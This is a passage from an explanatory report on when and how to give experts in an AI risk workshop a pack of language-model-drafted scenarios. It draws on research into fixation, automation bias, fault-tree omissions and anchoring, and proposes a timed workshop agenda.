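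The study's design partly explains the gap in similarity. People who had to save three ideas before opening the model can't have copied those three from it. The score also adds up an idea's resemblance to every suggestion the person received, so people who requested more suggestions would tend to score higher. Neither point matters much to an organizer, who wants those first ideas on paper because nobody can have taken them from the drafts.

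If Persson and colleagues are right that decision-makers rarely act on scenarios they feel no ownership of, a group that starts from a pack could produce a better report that goes unused.

Some participants' comments support the explanation that people make less effort. Fifteen of the 60 blamed the model's power and convenience for laziness or a lack of confidence, and one wrote that it left "no point in putting in the thought, time, or work". Another 13 felt the model had made them more capable.

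### Before or after the selection point

So far the evidence favors letting experts work alone before they see the drafts, but the drafts can come too late. *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment with 148 teams of three students at a Chinese university. Each team combined two everyday objects, such as shoes and a map, into new products. The teams spent 15 minutes searching for ideas, 15 minutes selecting and developing the best, and 10 minutes on a final review. The second stage began at the selection point, when a group stops collecting ideas and chooses which to keep.

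The researchers randomly assigned teams to five schedules of access to the same language model, DeepSeek V3.2. Four experts then rated every proposal without knowing which schedule the team had followed.

| Access to the model | Average rating | Written ideas at the selection point | Of these, the team's own | Proposals submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During search | 4.88 | 19.8 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
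| During search, with a warning | 4.71 | 13.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Throughout | 4.87 | 12.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| During selection | 4.52 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Never | 4.39 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 2.1 |

Teams with the model during search scored 0.36 points (0.62 standard deviations) higher than teams with it during selection, though both had it for 15 minutes and used it about equally often. The true difference could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.65 points, and it isn't statistically significant under the strictest corrections for testing several differences at once. Teams with the model during selection did not do detectably better than teams without AI. The assistant was also told to produce many ideas during search but to help refine them during selection, so the experiment compares two kinds of help as well as two times.

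A larger pool gives a team more good ideas to choose from. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best two of four ideas average 0.66 standard deviations above the mean, and the best two of 20 average 1.64. Using the spread of the actual ratings, Huang and colleagues calculated that choosing from 20 ideas instead of four should raise a team's score by 0.46 points. Teams with early access scored 0.49 points above teams without AI. The calculation assumes that teams always pick their best ideas and that the model's ideas are as good as the teams' own, so the close match is partly luck.

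Late teams used the model to start searching again. They spent 29 percent of their requests on new ideas, compared with 11 percent in the same stage for teams that had used the model all along. Only 11 percent of the ideas they had written down before the selection point appeared in their submissions, compared with 32 percent for teams without AI. Only the member who asked could see the model's answers, and late answers more often went into the submission without the other two members seeing them.

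The table also shows a drawback of early access, since teams that had the model during search wrote down only 1.3 ideas of their own, compared with 3.9 for teams without it. The true loss may be smaller, because the researchers counted only ideas in students' personal notes and credited the model with any idea that matched its output, even if a student had thought of it too. Still, this is the clearest sign in a group experiment that plentiful machine ideas replace people's own.

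A warning reduced copying but did not solve this problem. Teams in one group saw a note after each answer, warning that the output might be inaccurate or incomplete and encouraging them to discuss it. The share of submitted sentences that closely matched the model's text fell from 65 to 47 percent. Ratings did not change detectably, although the data are consistent with a loss of up to half a point. The warned teams also wrote down only 1.3 ideas of their own. A warning printed on the pack might therefore reduce copying without making experts search more for their own ideas.

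Huang and colleagues also had ten language models rate the proposals. The models gave higher ratings to proposals made with AI access, but their ratings did not differ between early and late access. Organizers who use a model to grade their workshop's output could therefore miss the effect of timing.

### Different goals for products and risks

In product design, it doesn't matter much who thought of the best idea. Most ideas can fail as long as one is excellent, which is why De Freitas and colleagues describe the search for ideas as a search for outliers.

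A risk workshop also needs good scenarios, but it can fail by leaving out a single risk that only one person would have named. Suppose each of the 48 invented experts has a 5 percent chance of listing the risk that hospital staff slowly lose skills they have handed over to software. If the experts work independently, the chance that at least one of them lists it is 1 − 0.95⁴⁸, or about 91 percent. Now suppose reading the pack first cuts each expert's chance to a third of that 5 percent, roughly the drop in the teams' own ideas in Huang and colleagues' experiment. The chance that anyone lists the risk falls to about 55 percent. The average quality of the list might still rise, and nobody would notice the loss unless the pack included that risk.

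Such rare ideas often come from personal experience. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, writers' stories relied less on personal experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy and crime when AI did more of the creative work. A nurse may have watched colleagues forget how to calculate a dose by hand, which a drafted scenario may not include. She is more likely to mention it if she hasn't just read five drafts about cyberattacks.

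The studies therefore bear on different products of a workshop:

- **The list of risks.** The fixation experiments and the fall in teams' own ideas are the most relevant evidence here. They favor private lists before the pack.
- **The ranking or shortlist.** The timing result of Huang and colleagues applies most directly to this step, because a table has to compare the drafts' risks with its own before it chooses. The pack should arrive before the selection point.
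- **Scenario descriptions and recommendations.** These most resemble product proposals, since a group needs a few good ones. Both Doshi and Hauser's better-rated stories and the high ratings for early access suggest that AI material can help.
- **Estimates of likelihood and severity.** None of these experiments measured them. The nearest evidence on timing comes from medicine.

The advice to write first is compatible with the advice not to wait too long, because Qin and colleagues' participants all saw the model's ideas before any selection point. For a list of risks, the best time to hand out the pack is probably after the experts have written privately and before the groups at each table choose. Meincke gave companies similar advice in Knowledge at Wharton, saying that starting with human ideas may help teams move in different directions. But no experiment here tested that exact order in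 groups, let alone with experts on AI risk.

### An AI opinion first or second

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 70 American doctors diagnosed written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. One group could see the AI's analysis before giving an answer. The other answered first, using ordinary resources such as medical databases, and then saw the AI's analysis and could revise.

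| How the cases were answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctors, then AI as a second opinion | 82% |
| AI as a first opinion, then doctors | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The article's abstract gives 90 percent for the AI alone, which appears to be the median.)

The three-point difference between first and second opinion could easily be due to chance. But on final diagnoses and next steps, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. This seems to count against letting experts work alone first.

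The reason may be that the AI was better at these cases than the doctors. Readers gain by closely following a source that is more accurate than they are, and doctors with AI did no better than the AI alone. An organizer usually can't know whether a draft about the next five years is more accurate than the experts who read it. If it is less accurate, following it closely would make their estimates worse.

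Having experts answer before they see the AI's work also leaves a record of what changed. After reading the AI's analysis, doctors improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. If they had seen the AI's analysis first, nobody could have identified those 12. The doctors' first answers also served as the trial's 75 percent baseline, so part of the rise to 82 percent may come from reconsidering the case. For estimates in a workshop, a record of the changes is worth having even if getting it makes the estimates somewhat less accurate.

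### Keeping the experts' answers from the model

Experts also influence the model. When doctors answered first, they pasted their answers into the same session as the case. The system was instructed to analyze the case independently before considering the doctor's view. Everett and colleagues compared the AI's lists with doctors' initial lists of three diagnoses in 29 cases from each group. The AI's list, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when the session included the doctor's answers, and in 3 percent when it did not.

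Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, repeated the test on 61 published cases, using 21 versions and settings of eight models. The model's list shared at least three diagnoses with the expert's in 66 percent of runs without the expert's notes and in 94 percent of runs with them.

Good notes made the models more accurate, partly because the models could repeat the right answer from them. Misleading notes, which left out the correct diagnosis, significantly reduced accuracy in 14 of the 21 versions. GPT-4o named the correct diagnosis 30 percentage points less often, while Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy barely fell. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure restored the lost accuracy in the three models where the researchers tried it. Newer models may resist misleading views quite well, but organizers can avoid the problem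 by not showing the model those views.

Suppose the organizers of the invented workshop use the registration form to ask experts about their concerns, and most answers mention cyberattacks. If the organizers paste the answers into the prompt, the model may draft eight cyberattack scenarios instead of five. The experts would then read their own opinions back and could mistake them for independent confirmation.

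Organizers should therefore generate and save the pack before they collect any answers from participants, using AI sessions without access to registration forms, earlier meeting notes or shared files. Outside experts can still suggest neglected harms for the model to develop, but they shouldn't also take part in the workshop. To find out what the experts' list lacks, a person or a separate AI session can later compare it with the saved pack. Asking the model to write new scenarios after reading the list would let the participants' answers influence the scenarios again.

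### Four possible schedules

The table compares four ways to time the pack in the invented workshop.

| Schedule | When experts see the pack | Main gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts first | Before they write anything | A quick start and many risks to choose from | No independent estimates, and probably fewer risks from the experts themselves |
| Experts first | After private work, before the selection point | The experts' own risks as well as the drafts' | 35 minutes of private work, and duplicates to merge |
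| Tables split | At the start for four tables, never for the other four | Two different kinds of list | Four tables choose without the drafts' ideas |
| Final gap check | After the tables have chosen | Choices free of the drafts' influence | Little time to examine what the drafts add |

Showing the drafts first makes sense when participants know little about the subject, or when the group already has its list of risks and mainly needs recommendations. It is a poor way to find neglected risks. Emailing the drafts a week ahead also shows them first, but with even less control, because some experts will read them closely and others not at all.

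In a workshop that both lists and rates risks, it is generally best for experts to write their own lists before they see the AI drafts. The main drawback is the extra time this takes. Experts may also defend the lists they have just written against better ideas in the drafts. Collecting the lists and removing the names before discussion should make it easier to drop weak entries.

Giving the pack of drafts to only some tables keeps it from influencing the whole room. If the drafts draw four tables toward cyberattacks, the other four can still explore other scenarios. Merging the lists takes longer, though, and experts at the no-draft tables may feel disadvantaged. Organizers can reduce these problems by having all 48 experts write privately first and then giving the pack to only four tables. They can also compare the two groups of tables, provided that they assign the tables at random.

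In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, drafts helped least when they came late, as they would in a final gap check, even though that looks like the safest option. Tired experts may accept three extra risks because they are well written and the session is nearly over, or may drop risks they had thought about for an hour to make room for them. The researchers' mathematical model suggests that the group should compare each late idea with those it has already chosen before accepting it, but they have not yet tested this. In the invented workshop, spending five minutes on each of the 12 drafts would take an hour, so it would be more practical for a facilitator to pick out the few that match nothing on the group's list and discuss only those.

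### A timed agenda

The following agenda for the invented workshop puts the experts first and takes three and a half hours.

| Start | Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 10 | The organizers explain the task without naming any AI risks |
| 9:10 | 20 | Each expert privately lists risks and hands in the list |
| 9:30 | 15 | Each expert privately rates 12 one-line events taken from the drafts |
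| 9:45 | 25 | Tables combine their lists, without names, and add to them |
| 10:10 | 10 | Break |
| 10:20 | 25 | Experts read the pack alone |
| 10:45 | 20 | Tables add risks from the pack and look for any that both lists lack |
| 11:05 | 25 | Selection point: each table chooses ten risks |
| 11:30 | 25 | Each expert privately rates the 12 events again, then the table's other choices |
| 11:55 | 35 | The whole room compares the results |

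The briefing should leave out sample AI risks because experts may fixate on them. Without a sample, though, some experts will misunderstand how to write up a risk. A sample from another field, such as a flood that closes a hospital, would show them the format and shouldn't draw them toward any particular AI risk.

The private lists take 16 hours of expert time (48 people for 20 minutes each), and the first ratings take another 12. The ratings are easier to cut, but without them there is no independent estimate for any event that an expert didn't list. A rating item such as "an AI-assisted attack shuts down a national payment system" also reveals the subject of a draft before the table discussions start, so the experts hand in their lists first. Only those lists show what they thought of unaided.

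Combining the lists without names follows De Freitas and colleagues' recommendation that people write privately, the organizers pool the ideas anonymously, and the group then reviews them. Anonymity helps junior participants, who may keep an odd idea to themselves when a senior colleague is listening. However, the group can't tell that the entry about hospital skills came from the only nurse, though she can still speak up for it. Six experts with five risks each produce 30 entries, so 25 minutes is tight.

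The half hour of individual reading allows about two minutes per draft. Having one person summarize the pack for each table would save time, but it would recreate the situation in the student teams, where one member saw the model's answer and the others didn't.

A risk that only one person named is most likely to be dropped when the table chooses its ten risks, because there could be 40 candidates by then and it will seldom win a vote. Each table could reserve two of its ten places for risks that appeared on a single private list and nowhere in the pack. This would push out two risks with more support, and some of the reserved places would go to risks that didn't merit one.

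If the experts can spare only three hours, the organizers can collect the private lists and first ratings online the week before and hold back the pack until the meeting. This saves 35 minutes of meeting time, but some experts will ask a chatbot for ideas at home, and their lists will no longer be independent of AI. The organizers can request that they not do this and ask on the form whether they did.

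## Checking the drafts for errors and gaps

In the agenda for the invented workshop, each expert has 25 minutes to read the pack alone. Organizers may count on experts to catch the language model's mistakes during this time, but experts can still make commission errors (accepting a false statement) and omission errors (overlooking a risk that no draft mentions). Most of the evidence on both comes from medicine, where researchers know the right answers and can count the errors.

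### Accepting wrong suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI in medical diagnosis and takes the clearest estimate of commission errors from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. They saw a suggested rating with each image and believed it came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

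| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. The drop probably overstates the harm somewhat, because correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the middle column.

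Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than radiologists see in practice, and that no patient depended on the readings. The experiment therefore shows that wrong advice can mislead experts, but not how often it does so in a hospital. The first objection is weaker for scenario drafts, since organizers rarely know how many errors a pack contains. The experiment also began with ten correct suggestions. If workshop organizers likewise put their most careful drafts first, experts may check the later ones less.

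Qazi and colleagues tested written advice from a language model, which is closer to a pack of drafts. Their trial, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual medical resources. The control group saw the model's unmodified recommendations, which were free of errors. For the other group, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

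The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports average diagnostic reasoning scores of 84.9 percent in the control group and 73.3 percent in the group with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the control group and 76.1 percent in the other group. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably larger than the average loss.

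About 70 percent of participants in both groups chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Workshop experts have less choice, because they have come to discuss the pack.

The control group received good advice, so the trial can't show whether faulty advice is worse than none. A simulation with 223 healthcare professionals suggests it is. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, while incorrect advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline.

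People don't seem to notice when an AI's mistakes mislead them. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5 percent of the time when an AI system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40 percent of the time when it suggested a wrong one, but their confidence did not follow the system's accuracy. Organizers may therefore learn little about a draft's errors by asking experts how sure they are that it is sound.

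Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. So a pack written by a consultant needs as much checking as one written by a model, and hiding that a model wrote the drafts probably wouldn't make experts more careful.

### Overlooking what is missing

Sánchez also describes a small study of omission errors, in which readers overlook cancers that an AI failed to mark. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. The researchers had deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong.

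The classic experiments on this problem are much older and involve no AI. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a study the three had published two years earlier about fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail. Their tree showed why a car might not start. The full tree had six main branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh branch covered "all other problems".

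College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. Ninety-three saw the full tree, 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The instructions told all of them that the main categories probably did not cover every possibility.

Anyone who noticed a gap could allow for it by attributing more failures to "all other problems". Students with the full tree attributed 39 percent of failures to starting, ignition and mischief, and 7.8 percent to other problems. Students who never saw those three branches should have put about 46.8 percent under other problems. They put 14 percent there and attributed most of the rest to the causes they could see. The battery's share, for example, was 43 percent, compared with 26 percent among students with the full tree.

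The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The last column of the table shows how much of the missing branches' share people moved to "all other problems". For the first row, that is (14.0 − 7.8) / 39.0, or 16 percent.

| Group | Branches removed | Given to "all other" | Correct adjustment | Missing share recovered |
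|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues concluded that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the gap as the students. In the last column, however, the mechanics recovered more than twice as much of the missing share as students with the same tree. The groups were small enough that this could be chance, but a later study of the same effect, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, though they too failed to adjust completely. Expertise seems to reduce omission errors without removing them.

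A second experiment by Slovic and colleagues confirmed the result. It also found that people who saw a tree with missing branches judged starting failures as a whole to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did. An incomplete list can therefore make the overall danger look smaller.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people leave so little for causes missing from a fault tree. People may assume that whoever drew the tree included the main causes, which would make the students' judgments reasonable. They may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or the missing causes may not come to mind. The third explanation had the broadest support, and uncertainty about the branches sometimes added to the problem. Varying the credibility of the tree's cover story showed that credibility explained none of the effect, although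 participants had clear ideas about what makes a fault tree credible.

The right remedy depends on why people overlooked the missing causes. If they trusted the tree, a warning that it was incomplete should largely solve the problem. A warning would help less if the causes didn't come to mind, because it gives people a reason to search but doesn't help them find anything. The students had already received a mild warning in their instructions. People may trust a language model in ways that they didn't trust a diagram in 1994, so trust could play a larger part today.

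### Why a pack of 12 has the same problem

Like a fault tree, a pack of scenarios lists ways things could go wrong, but it usually has no branch for all other problems. Suppose the organizers of the invented workshop ask experts to divide 100 points among the most likely sources of serious harm from AI, and the harms that the pack omits deserve 30 of those points. If the experts allow for the gap as well as the mechanics did, they will reserve about 12 points for those harms. The other 18 will go to the scenarios in the pack. Five of the 12 drafts describe cyberattacks, so cyberattacks will probably receive many of those 18 points. The organizers will see nothing wrong in the results, because the points will still add up to 100.

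Rating each scenario separately avoids this transfer of points, but a risk outside the pack then gets no rating. The organizers could add a thirteenth item, "a serious harm from AI that none of these scenarios describes", and ask experts to rate it. The fault-tree results suggest that experts will rate this item too low, so it works better as a reminder than as an estimate.

Equal lengths and neat numbering may make a pack look finished. But if Russo and Kolzow are right that credibility plays little part, an untidy pack would probably have the same problem.

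### Evidence that experts resist

Other studies are more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 specialists and 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of the patients first spent about three and a half minutes with a chatbot, which asked about their symptoms and wrote a report for the specialist that included preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. For the other patients, the specialist received only their age and sex.

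The researchers then tested whether a statistical classifier could identify which patients had used the chatbot from the physicians' notes. It performed close to chance (F1 score of 0.57, where 1 is perfect). The two groups' notes also did not differ significantly in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, test orders or treatment plans. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the model's text.

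It is good evidence against copying, but the trial made copying difficult. Physicians read the report on the patient's phone so that they couldn't paste it into their notes, and they spent an average of 15 seconds on it. A workshop expert has far more time with a draft and may be free to reuse its sentences.

The trial is weaker evidence about errors, because the researchers planted none. Where the chatbot's diagnosis was right, a physician who accepted it without thinking would have written the same thing as one who worked it out independently. The chatbot's report and the physician's notes substantially agreed on the diagnosis in about two-thirds of cases and disagreed in no more than 6 percent. In the rest, the physician had written nothing to compare. Of the 72 specialists who found the chatbot useful for their decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features,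 so the reports may well have had some influence that the classifier missed.

Ziadeh and Knoche's review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine paid online crowd workers to do unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two gave people with medical knowledge a task that wasn't part of their work. The three that had experts do their own kind of task found much weaker bias. (These subtotals add to ten, so the review appears to count one study twice.) All four studies without automation bias also used experts on suitable tasks.

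This pattern would be encouraging for workshops, but it rests on few studies, and another difference could explain it. Most of the studies that found bias asked people to make predictions, which is harder than judging a present condition. AI risk experts who read a scenario are doing familiar work, which should reduce the bias, but they are also making predictions, which should increase it. In Dratsch's experiment, wrong suggestions badly misled radiologists reading mammograms, even though they were experts doing familiar work.

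### Stakes, incentives and ease of checking

Ziadeh and Knoche think incentives explain much of the difference. Crowd workers earn more by finishing quickly, and people put little effort into a task that doesn't affect their own work. Tao's specialists had a patient in front of them and were responsible for the outcome, while Dratsch's radiologists knew their readings would affect nobody.

The stakes in a scenario workshop may be closer to those in a laboratory than to those in a clinic. The experts care about the subject, but accepting a bad scenario will not cause immediate harm, and few people will remember in five years who approved it. Organizers can raise the stakes a little by recording who made each check and telling the experts who will use the results.

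How easy the AI's output is to check probably matters too. Sánchez notes that AI has helped doctors most clearly where it marks a spot on an image that the doctor can inspect. In a large Swedish screening trial, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. A written diagnosis is harder to verify, because checking it takes much the same reasoning as reaching it independently. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. A BI-RADS rating is also a conclusion, with no marked spot for the radiologist to check.

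When advice is hard to check, people can also reject good advice. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, against 74 percent for those without it, though GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test this. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' later trial gained more from their AI, so the result isn't inevitable. Still, organizers shouldn't judge a check by how many statements the experts strike out, because some of those statements may be correct.

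### Why a scenario is harder to check than a diagnosis

No test available today can confirm or refute the claim that an AI-assisted attack will shut down a national payment system within five years, as a biopsy eventually can for a radiologist's rating. Waiting would only partly help, because estimates of 10 percent and 30 percent are both compatible with the attack never happening.

Ziadeh and Knoche distinguish diagnostic tasks, which have verifiable answers and nearly complete data, from prognostic tasks, which require predictions from incomplete data. A doctor's forecast for a single patient is prognostic but can draw on thousands of earlier patients, while many harms from AI have no earlier cases.

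Experts on AI also disagree about the conditions under which a scenario would unfold. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report* that AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically before 2030, and that evidence on risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. An expert who thinks one of these paths is more likely therefore can't call a draft wrong just because it assumes another.

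Some statements in a draft are easier to check than others, as the draft about the payment system shows.

| Statement in the draft | Can experts check it now? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the country's banks depend on one software supplier | Yes | Ask a bank supervisor for the figures |
| If the supplier fails, payments stop | Partly | Look at past outages and the banks' backup plans |
| Attackers using AI will break into the supplier within five years | No | Compare reasons and independent estimates |

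Confidence in the first statement may wrongly carry over to the third. A correct fact about the banks could have the same effect as the ten correct ratings at the start of Dratsch's experiment, even though the fact gives no reason to believe the forecast.

Statements about what AI can do belong in the first row, but they go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. By the end of the year, the leading agents often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. A language model trained mainly on older text may describe weaker systems than those already on sale, and an expert on banking or hospitals may not notice that the description is outdated.

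### Remedies that do and don't help

The best-supported remedy is to have people form a view before they see the AI's advice. Ziadeh and Knoche report that showing AI recommendations first increases reliance on them, while letting people form a hypothesis first can lead to more appropriate use and more accurate decisions. Even so, doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial who answered first made some answers worse after seeing the AI's analysis, and wrong AI advice overturned 7 percent of correct judgments in a pathology experiment described in the next section.

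Private lists and first ratings already apply this remedy to the risks as a whole, and organizers can also apply it to single statements. Before the lawyer reads the draft in which a regulator switches off a faulty AI system, a facilitator can ask her which powers the regulator has. She is more likely to notice that the draft gets those powers wrong if she has just recalled the law.

The evidence for training in AI is weaker. The 20-hour course did not prevent errors among Qazi's physicians, but all of them had taken it, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, Qazi and colleagues' trial of access to a model, has the same limitation because all 60 of its physicians had AI training. Knowledge of the subject seems more likely to help. The most experienced radiologists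 were best at resisting wrong suggestions, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI output more often. An organizer with a limited budget should probably spend it on finding the right lawyer before offering everyone a course on language models.

According to both reviews of medical AI, explaining a recommendation can increase people's trust in it without helping them judge whether it is correct. A language model can produce a fluent explanation for almost any claim. A link to a source is more useful, but only if someone opens it.

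Signals of the model's confidence could direct experts' attention to weak points. The designers of the autism system plan to show beside each suggestion how certain the system is, and Sánchez favors displaying uncertainty explicitly. But a signal helps only if it tracks accuracy, and for a claim about the next five years there is no record to test it against. Organizers might therefore limit the signals to claims about the present and have the model mark each one for which it has no source. Experts may still skip the unmarked claims, just as the screening readers overlooked cancers that the AI had not marked.

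A general warning does little to reduce omissions. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, student teams that received a warning wrote down no more ideas of their own than teams that didn't.

### Dividing the work of checking

Before the workshop, two or three specialists who won't attend should check the facts in the drafts, and the organizers should correct any errors they find. Experts learn little from catching a wrong date, and doing so during the workshop would take up the time of all 48 people in the room.

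To catch the errors that remain, it is better to give each expert two drafts to check closely than to ask everyone to check all 12. Six experts at each table can then cover the whole pack. They might spend five minutes on each of their two drafts and the other 15 minutes reading the remaining ten. Each expert marks every factual statement in their assigned drafts as true, false or "can't tell" and names the weakest step in each story. The "can't tell" option matters because unsure readers otherwise tend to let a statement stand.

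With eight tables, eight people check each draft. If they work independently and each has a 30 percent chance of spotting a particular error, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94 percent. The chance will be lower for errors that fool most experts. The tables also have to share the errors they find. Facilitators can collect the forms after the reading and show the confirmed errors on a screen before the selection point. None of the studies above tested such a form, so organizers should try it on a few colleagues first.

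### Searching for gaps with the pack put away

Experts need separate time to check for gaps, because someone judging what a draft contains is unlikely to think about what all 12 drafts leave out. Specialists added risks to Fröhling and colleagues' lists, which shows that asking for additions works to some extent even when experts can see the lists.

Putting the pack away should help further, because the fault-tree experiments suggest that people overlook missing causes while others are in view. This is an inference, since none of these experiments tested whether people find more gaps with the pack put away than with it in view.

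The agenda allows 20 minutes for adding risks after the reading. The experts could spend the first five minutes writing alone with the pack face down, the next five on a set of prompts, and the last ten combining the results with the pack.

Slovic and colleagues list ways in which experts have overlooked disasters, and these are good material for the prompts. The table pairs each one with an invented example of an AI risk it might bring to mind.

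| Prompt | What experts overlooked | AI risk it might suggest |
|---|---|---|
| How could people misuse or misread the system? | Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems | A nurse misreads a correct alert and gives the wrong dose |
| Which side effects has nobody studied? | The pesticide DDT was in wide use before scientists considered its side effects | Children who learn to read with a chatbot develop an unexpected weakness |
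| How could one part damage another? | In the DC-10 airliner, a loss of pressure in the cargo hold destroyed vital controls | A fault in a scheduling assistant disables a hospital's emergency calls |
| What builds up slowly? | Scientists were slow to discover the effects of acid rain | Hospital staff lose skills they have handed over to software |
| How will people respond to a safety measure? | Dams and levees encouraged building on flood plains | A bank dismisses its human checkers after buying an AI monitor |
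| Which safeguards could fail together? | One fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant | An AI system and its backup rely on the same model |

The prompt about slow effects would probably have led the experts to the loss of hospital skills, which the 12 drafts and the table with the four extra cyberattacks both missed. But a list of prompts has gaps too, so the experts should write without it first. To measure how well the search works, organizers can deliberately leave a known risk out of the pack and count how many tables find it, as a later section explains.

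## Asking experts how likely each scenario is

A draft with no factual errors can still change how likely experts think its events are. Sometimes a number does this, such as the unsupported 30 percent chance in the payment-system draft. The story can do it too, because it makes one path to the harm easy to picture. An organizer can delete every number in a few minutes but has to keep the story, because the experts came to discuss it.

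### How a number pulls an estimate

Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes the classic anchoring experiment. The researchers spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who got a 10 and 45 percent among people who got a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

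Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number and move toward a plausible answer, but stop too soon. An expert who reads "30 percent" might lower it only until it no longer seems absurd, perhaps to 18. A later explanation is selective recall. To decide whether 30 percent could be right, the expert thinks of reasons why it might be, such as past bank outages. She still has those reasons in mind when she makes her own estimate, and doesn't think of reasons for a lower one, such as the banks' backup systems.

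Neither explanation is secure. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues reasoned that people with less time to adjust should end up closer to the anchor, but four studies with 898 participants did not show this. The results of *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, an experiment with 1,968 participants, fit adjustment better than selective recall. They also fit the idea that people lean on an anchor when their own knowledge is vague.

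The metastudy found that anchoring was stronger when people had other things to keep in mind and when the anchor was extreme, and weaker among people who felt they knew the subject. A page break between the anchor and the question made little or no difference, so moving a draft's forecast to the page before the question probably won't protect experts from anchoring.

The anchoring effect is well supported overall. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, reports an average effect of 0.83 standard deviations, which stays large after a correction for journals' preference for positive findings. But the effect shrinks or disappears when the number is random, measures something else or just happens to be nearby. According to Replication Index, a research blog, one replication that used such an incidental number found almost no effect (0.04 standard deviations). The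 "12" on the cover of a pack is therefore unlikely to matter. A stated probability for the event experts are about to rate is a greater risk, because it is on the same scale as their ratings and they may assume the model's figure has a sound basis.

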